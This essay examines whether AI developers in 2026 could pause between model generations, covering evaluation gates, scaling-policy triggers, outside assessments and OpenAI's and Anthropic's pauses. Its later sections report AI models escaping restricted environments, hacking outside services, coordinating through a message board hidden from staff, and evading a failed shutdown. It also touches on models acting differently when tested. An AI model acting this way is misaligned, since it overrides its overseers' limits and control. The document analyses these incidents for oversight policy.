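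By then the reviewers have a working model to examine. As 日本時事新聞 reports, some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of staff's work with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. The reviewers also need to know how easy the model is to monitor. If a model's written reasoning states that it intends to cheat, it is easier to catch than a model that leaves this out.

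Once the model passes, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its AI. The company still monitors everything the model does, and it generally requires staff who use Codex to turn on an automatic check that sends risky actions back to them.

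A refusal would keep the model away from the company's code and messages, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the model from doing research. OpenAI has used models still in the research stage for large projects, such as having a team of 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In principle, researchers could ask an isolated model for a better training algorithm and implement it themselves.

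Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment and covers the process in a section of its *Risk Report*. By August 2026 the company had built two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model, called Model 1 and Model 2. Anthropic had not released Model 2, the more capable of the two, but staff already relied heavily on it to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

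### Allowing release

The decision to release a model usually rests on more evidence than the other decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the release could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and how well those protections work. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. For the most capable models, the company also brings in outside testers and reviews the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behavior has changed.

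If a developer refuses to release a model, customers can't use it, including those who would misuse it, and the developer loses sales. The developer's own researchers can still use it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. That pause applied to a step that comes after internal use.

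Model 2 was speeding up Anthropic's engineering before customers could use it. Withholding a model from release could slow an intelligence explosion indirectly, since lost sales leave less money for chips, and it stops other companies from using the model in their own AI research. But the release decision comes too late to prevent the model from helping to build the next one.

### Letting the model work on its successor

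Using a model to help develop its successor completes the feedback loop, but companies seldom decide on this separately from giving staff access to the model. An engineer who gets access to a new model on Monday can use it to improve the training code the same day. A company could separate the two decisions by letting staff use the model for other work while barring it from training code, experiments and evaluations. Research would then continue with older models or human labor. This restriction would stop little other work, so it would cost the company less than cancelling a training run.

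The closest equivalent in OpenAI's policy is a pair of thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The policy then requires tighter security. The High threshold for cyberattack skills also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, but the High threshold for self-improvement does not itself require them. A model could therefore make every researcher much more productive without triggering a pause.

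The upper threshold, Critical, means fully automated AI research. A model can reach it by either of two measures:

- it works as a superhuman research scientist;
- it produces a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace. At that pace, the company would go through about three generations before the second measure was met if "several months" means three, and six or seven if it means six. The first measure could give an earlier warning, but someone would have to judge what makes a research scientist superhuman.

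At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In April 2025 it had not yet specified them, and it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. How much the halt constrains OpenAI therefore depends on the standard it eventually writes. The Safety Advisory Group also aims to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and the framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By September it was working on a new framework for its training rules.

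### Anthropic's changing triggers

The first version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have received one. A model met this test if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used elapsed time for these improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect. The policy then committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic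 harm without adequate safeguards, so a bad result could in principle stop training as well as release.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) reorganised the assessments around Risk Reports. In these reports, which appear every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and how well it has reduced them. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the company's safety goals.

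Commentators disagreed about whether this was an improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI welcomed the greater transparency but noted that it still depends largely on self-reporting. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice.

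GovAI is right that a broken promise would be worse than a modest one. But a periodic report, unlike a gate, does not by itself delay training. A company can start its next training run before it publishes an August report on what its models could do in July, unless another rule makes it wait.

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, keeps the Risk Reports and sets rules for their timing, publication and external review. Since version 3.2, in April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has had more power over that review. The trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This makes it harder for the company to choose sympathetic reviewers, but a critical review does not by itself stop a run.

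The capability thresholds have also changed. The 2025 policy set the upper threshold for AI research at a rate of progress that would fit two years of average 2018–2024 growth in effective compute into one. METR later estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, which sounds similar, but its baseline was the company's own recent past. By then Anthropic had already changed the threshold, and its August *Risk Report* lists the updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. A company may have good reason to revise a threshold, since early definitions are often vague. But if it can change the threshold as its models approach it, the decision whether to stop stays open until the last moment.

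### A fourfold trigger when progress speeds up

A compute trigger fires more often as progress speeds up, and a calendar trigger doesn't. Suppose the effective compute of a company's best model grows tenfold a year. The time T, in years, that it takes to grow fourfold satisfies

10^T = 4

so T is about 0.6. The trigger fires roughly every 220 days, or a little over seven months. If progress becomes ten times faster, a tenfold increase takes a tenth of a year and the trigger fires every 22 days.

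| Pace of progress | Fourfold trigger fires every | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 220 days | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| Twice as fast | 110 days | 3.2× | 10× |
| Ten times as fast | 22 days | about 320× | 100,000× |

At the original pace, it makes little difference whether a company tests every six months or after every fourfold increase in effective compute. At ten times the pace, a company that tests after every fourfold increase would test eight times in six months, while a company on a six-month schedule may produce a single report covering a 100,000-fold increase. Growth that fast might not last, because a full year of it would multiply effective compute by ten billion. But even three months of it would call for about four compute-based tests before the six-month test was due.

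The tenfold rate is an assumption. Anthropic estimated in its 2025 policy that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the trigger would fire every four to five months even without any speed-up from automated research.

If a trigger fires every 22 days and a proper assessment takes 30, the next assessment falls due before the first is finished. Without a rule that makes development wait, the assessments would pile up or get shorter. If the company did make development wait, each fourfold step would take 52 days. That is still more than four times the original pace, but people would finish examining each step before the next began.

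The company also can't check the trigger until it has a model to test. Suppose it trains each model in a single 90-day run, starts the next run as soon as one ends, and tests only finished models. At the fastest pace in the table, each model would have about 290 times the effective compute of the one before, and the company would pass four triggers at once. Testing in the middle of a run, as Anthropic's 2023 policy required, would catch some of the increase earlier, but not the part that comes from algorithms the company adopted on the run's first day. Someone also has to estimate how much the algorithms have improved, which may be hardest when AI systems are changing them every week.

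### What the law counts as a new model

Rules that apply to each new model also need a definition of "new model". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as internal agents that substantially advance what its AI can do. It covers updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

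Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and anything its developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could therefore greatly improve a model through reinforcement learning without legally creating a new one. But another company that modifies the model using more than a third of the original training computation will generally count as the provider of a new model.

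The EU's Code of Practice is a set of voluntary rules that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It deals with improvements to existing models by requiring updated reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company applies the Code, requires it to update its report on a model if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, such as further post-training that materially changes what the model can do. OpenAI also checks every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. A model doesn't need one if its capabilities have not materially changed, if it counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.

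The exception for a coming release spares developers from updating a report that will soon be out of date. But a developer that released a more capable model every three weeks could use the exception every time. The six-month check would then never require an update, and outsiders would have to rely on the reports for new models and on the developer's judgement of what counts as a material change.

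California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". Large developers decide for themselves which modifications qualify, and the law requires them to explain how in their safety frameworks.

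Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to somebody outside the company, so internal use doesn't trigger this report. But large developers must review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. At the fastest pace in the table, effective compute would grow about 320-fold between quarterly summaries.

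Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a developer to get official permission before it starts a training run or uses a model to work on its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legislation that goes further, with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and requirements for testing, audits and outside evaluators who work within the companies.

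## What testing between generations can show

Tests and outside evaluators can inform a decision to pause only if the results arrive in time. The case for natural pause points assumes that they will, since its third premise is that people can examine a finished model before it does more research. In 2026, outside evaluators had much more access to the leading AI companies than before. Their work gives a fair idea of what such an examination can find and how long it takes.

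### What people need to know before the next run

People deciding whether to let a new model work on its successor need to know what the model can do, how it behaves, and how much it would speed up the next cycle.

Tests of ability are the most developed. METR gives models tasks that take a skilled person a known length of time, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks two years later. Mythos Preview managed at least sixteen hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. Reviewers at a gate mostly want to rule abilities out, but a test with too few hard tasks can show only the minimum a model can do.

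Behavior is harder to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Models may also notice they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would.

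The effect on the next cycle is the question most specific to an intelligence explosion, and every common way of answering it has a known flaw. In a controlled trial, developers do some tasks with AI and some without, and researchers compare the two. But developers increasingly keep back the tasks where they expect AI to help most. METR (2026) concluded in February that its latest trial probably gave a lower bound for this reason, and that the problem would get worse as AI improved. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped.)

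Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people judging their own productivity. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of 3. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which developers had overestimated how much AI helped them. In Anthropic's March poll of its researchers, the median estimate was about four times as much output with AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

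Code output yields yet another estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers. Kwa (2026), also of METR, applied standard economic models to Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code per engineer. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the speed-up is more than twofold in every model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

An outside check can be inconclusive even when the developer cooperates. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic's staff survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of what people had learned since the release, including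 METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field.

METR published this review on May 8. The review was sound, but Anthropic's researchers had been using the next generation, a stronger model called Mythos Preview, since March at the latest.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most thorough public attempt to measure AI's effect on the pace of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to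 analyse the data.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose on this scale before and after October 2025. They have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, is that progress is twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A year's progress at the old pace would take about nine months at 1.3 times that pace and four months at 3 times, so it is also very uncertain how long a future pause would have to be to make up for the acceleration.

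The figure depends on which models are included. It falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are counted. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Adding unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz writes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. People outside Anthropic lacked the data to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace, and the two call for different responses.

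The kinds of tasks tested also limit what the result shows. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press that METR warned the acceleration might apply only to work that a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" work that is harder to define. More of Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on its benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further gains.

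METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, but it is much less certain of its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the shares simply add up, the pace without AI's help would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI raises it to twice the old one, a factor of about 1.7. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

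A doubling may sound modest beside the claims about code. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. The steps are these:

1. Effective compute grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all of the extra growth. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit of growth each. Doubling the total from two units to four then requires three units from algorithms, so progress in algorithms must triple. Cotra's own range is 2 to 3 times, after allowing for doubt about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
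2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor. Tripling output without extra computing therefore takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace.

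Cotra estimates that researchers sped up roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. The estimate depends heavily on the second step. If experiments matter more than labor, researchers must have sped up more than tenfold to produce the same doubling, and if experiments matter less, the speed-up was smaller. The calculation also shows why a test of a model's coding skill can't directly forecast the next cycle.

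Much of METR's best evidence remains secret. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. METR saw evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would want this evidence to judge how big the next step might be. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's uncertain, so full access would not have settled everything.

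Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions.

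### A threshold at two

A factor of two matters because it is part of Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under its July 2026 policy, as Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic reaches that threshold when overall progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

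In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The review appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. Anthropic said in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

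People would be unlikely to agree on whether the company was above or below two. A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and Ord's warning about reading a trend from a few months of data also applies. It would be a mistake to treat "not yet" as permission to carry on as before. If measurements are this rough, a company that wants to stop at two has to start its review when its estimate is still well below two.

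### Evaluators inside the companies

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders mostly worked from documents the company gave them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

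On October 15 Anthropic announced a different arrangement. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article in Japanese, reports that six METR staff got nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of their risk analysis. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and share their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

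A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups to work on site: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover the scope of each assessment, conflicts of interest, and disclosure periods before publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. Many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of that promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

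Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the assessments, which examines whether models try to subvert their own alignment or their successors', whether training encourages this, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo could not reach a definite finding. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller pilot, which examines whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviors such as deception and manipulation.

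These projects take weeks or months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for this kind of work, gives another example. METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated how agents had behaved in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The visit was planned for two days but lasted six.

| Evaluator and company | Time | Subject |
|---|---|---|
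| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | AI's effect on the pace of research |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | 6 days on site | Agents' behavior in one incident |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months, six people | Subversion during training, testing and internal use |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |

If new models appear about every four months, METR's eleven-week project would take up nearly two-thirds of the time between them, and Apollo's four-month project would take up all of it. Each project also covers only part of what people need to know. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that METR's three-week pilot on monitoring internal agents left out some of the questions the paper recommends, and suggests that later assessments test whether staff act on the alerts.

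One response is to assess each company periodically as a whole instead of assessing particular models, as METR (2025) planned in its November progress report. Evaluators who are already inside a company when a model appears are more likely to reach an answer quickly, because they don't need to spend the first weeks learning how the company works. But periodic assessments are less closely tied to each new generation. The agreements cover access and publication, and the companies still decide when to begin the next training run.

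### Small steps and large ones

The size of each step affects what an examination can achieve, even if every examination lasts equally long. If capability rises 64-fold in total, a developer who doubles it each time builds six new models, at levels 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. A developer who multiplies it by eight each time builds two, at 8 and 64. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at level 20, which nobody knows in advance. The first developer encounters it in the model at 32, after people have had time to study the one at 16. The second encounters it at 64, when the best model people have studied is at 8. In general, the first model past a danger level can overshoot it by as much as one whole step.

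Small steps also let people learn from mistakes they can recover from. With Opus 4.6, the evidence that convinced METR came after release, from tests and from what the model had failed to do in the world. Relying on such evidence is reasonable when a model is only a little stronger than one people already understand. After a very large step, the evidence that comes after release might be a disaster. Intermediate models also let people check their forecasts. If staff predict that the model at 16 won't be able to do a task and it does the task easily, they have reason to distrust their prediction for 32.

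The opposing worry is that small increases in capability can each pass review but add up to a very large one. If no model may be more than three times as capable as the last, six successive doublings would all pass, and the developer would end up with a model 64 times as capable as the one it started with. Small changes are also harder to detect with imprecise tests. Reviewers also get used to approving models. After five have caused no trouble, a reviewer who wants to refuse the sixth has to explain what is different this time, even though the good record comes from weaker models.

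This objection is strong against comparing each model only with the one before, but much weaker against small steps in general, because reviewers can compare each model with a fixed point. Anthropic's 2025 policy did something similar by measuring growth from the last model that received a full assessment, so two successive doublings would reach its fourfold trigger. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, covers an update to an existing model only when the gain is unexpectedly large, so a long series of expected gains could pass without review.

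Smaller steps require more reviews. With a 30-day review after each model, the first developer spends 180 days on reviews and the second spends 60. The safer route therefore needs three times as much of the reviewers' attention, which is already scarce.

### People as the slowest part

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes the shortage of human attention with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When one part of a process gets faster, the parts that don't will limit the overall pace. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole process speeds up by

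1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If human review takes up a fifth of a development cycle and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times. Even if everything else took no time, the cycle could be at most five times faster. Similarly, the hypothetical 30-day review rule limits the speed-up to four times, because 30 days is a quarter of the original 120-day cycle.

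Anthropic's code review backlog is one example of this. The same thing happened outside engineering, where staff working with capable models produced far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become an organization's most important skill.

METR, however, found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, Lorica reports. Both can be right if a company clears its bottlenecks about as fast as they appear. For example, when engineers can't read all the code, they can have Claude read some of it, and work speeds up again. Anthropic redacted the details of this analysis, so outsiders can't tell which human steps still slow the company down.

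Slow human review may be the only stage of an intelligence explosion at which anyone still understands what is happening, so removing it could take away a chance to pause. But a manager trying to finish a model sees it as waste, and a company can remove it for ordinary engineering reasons, even before rivals put pressure on its testing time. Slow review doesn't help by itself, because an engineer who approves five hundred changes a day without understanding them delays the work without protecting anyone.

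### Letting AI do the testing

AI can shorten some of this work. In the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to analyze. A person reading one entry every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 400 working days to read the message board alone. AI-assisted analysis made the job feasible and cost roughly $400,000.

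AI testers are most useful when they find something. If an AI tester reports that a model cheated, a person can rerun the case and look. If it reports no problems, people have to trust that it searched well. Suppose reviewers think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a certain serious fault. If the tester catches such faults a third of the time, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 22%. If it catches them 90% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 4%. (The first rate is about what Anthropic estimated for its automated code reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents, though ordinary bugs are not the same as bad behavior in a model.)

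Reviewers can estimate what share of faults a tester catches by planting known faults and counting how many it finds. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, which gets harder as models develop abilities that people haven't seen before. Running the same tester repeatedly isn't enough, because it may miss the same kind of fault every time, and a tester closely related to the model being tested may share the fault it is looking for.

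AI could sensibly run the tests and search the records while people choose the questions, check a sample of the results and decide what to do. That could shorten a month-long review to a week without losing much. But the review serves no purpose if nobody with the power to refuse understands the evidence well enough to decide whether to do so. For example, OpenAI's requirement that a colleague write a dissent report would lose most of its value if one model wrote the dissent, another answered it, and an executive read a one-page summary of both.

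Some evidence also takes time to accumulate. With additional AI testers, METR could have gotten through its files on Opus 4.6 in an afternoon, but those testers could not have produced the months of outside use that helped METR accept Anthropic's conclusion.

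## When AI companies stopped training or release in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their own pauses than other AI companies do. In 2026 OpenAI interrupted training twice, withdrew one model from staff use, delayed another and cancelled the release of a third. The same year, Anthropic limited who could use its strongest models. These cases give some evidence on the fourth premise, that people have the time, authority and will to act on what they find.

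### Withdrawing a model from staff

One of OpenAI's stops involved a model already in internal use. It could work alone for very long periods, and in May the company announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited group of staff used it under monitoring, it often kept looking for ways around technical restrictions, where earlier models gave up. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then published them on a public website.

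None of OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had caught this behavior, so the company paused access. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When they replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and had seen no serious breach by July 20, several weeks later.

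This fits the definition of a pause point well. People had a working model to examine, its use stopped, and it resumed only after they had checked the changes. But they found the fault because the model was already in use, so they would have missed it in a review required before internal use.

The pause also couldn't undo what the model had already contributed to AI research. When tested on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it had found a better way to reduce the size of the adjustments towards the end of training. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, and they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The gain is tiny, but it shows a rival's model building on a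 training improvement found by OpenAI's unreleased model.

### August: Astra and the largest run

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The agents had been working together for months, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know existed. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

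As an emergency measure, the company first paused frontier models in any job on its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

Within weeks, test results led OpenAI to pause some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the July breach. Over a few days in early August, the tests showed that Astra was much better at coding and cybersecurity than earlier models. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack skills in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical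 cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

OpenAI acted quickly here on uncertain evidence. It treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to stop some of the work, while Anthropic decided that month that an estimated research speed-up of just under 2x was not yet enough.

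The stop did not cover Astra work that met the new security rules, although the Preparedness Framework calls for a halt at the Critical level. By August 18, some of Astra's training and testing met the rules, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first. It also said on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

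Along with the hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run, OpenAI disclosed on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended monitoring to more jobs. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns, though the company had already withdrawn the long-running model from staff.

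The two-week pause gave staff time to improve security and monitoring, while OpenAI held the largest run until smaller ones provided evidence, and set no date for it. The hold is more relevant to an automated intelligence explosion because it made a more powerful model depend on what people learned from weaker ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood the range of its models' capabilities as it trained stronger ones.

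Some of the new safeguards will slow OpenAI long after the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it, although the figure varies a lot between jobs. With a fixed number of chips, a job that consisted entirely of running monitored models would go about a sixth slower. Over a year, that would add up to a two-month delay, longer than the pause itself, but it would not create a pause point.

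GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and was already available on September 11, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described its launch as a major leap. OpenAI therefore took between 25 and 35 days to go from being unable to rule out a Critical capability to releasing the model, about as long as the 30-day review in the made-up example. A month may be enough to move jobs onto safer systems and test the safeguards around a release, but it gives people much less chance to see faults like those the long-running model showed only in use.

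### September: the run that didn't stop

OpenAI's next pause began during a training run. On September 20, a model was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

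Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause a run if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. Even without an automatic shutdown, the run should therefore have stopped about 45 minutes after the breach, but it took about two hours and 45 minutes. That is a small share of a training run that lasts weeks, but the long-running model had needed only an hour to get out of its environment. In August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. A legal duty to have such a switch would do little good unless developers also had to test it on real runs.

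OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach it, and monitoring detected the breach, but detection helped only once a person or working software stopped the run.

After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. Before resuming, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (attacking their own system to look for weaknesses). This pause was much broader than the one in August. Unlike the simple 30-day review rule, it also limited research during the wait, because OpenAI's strongest models could do much less research without tools.

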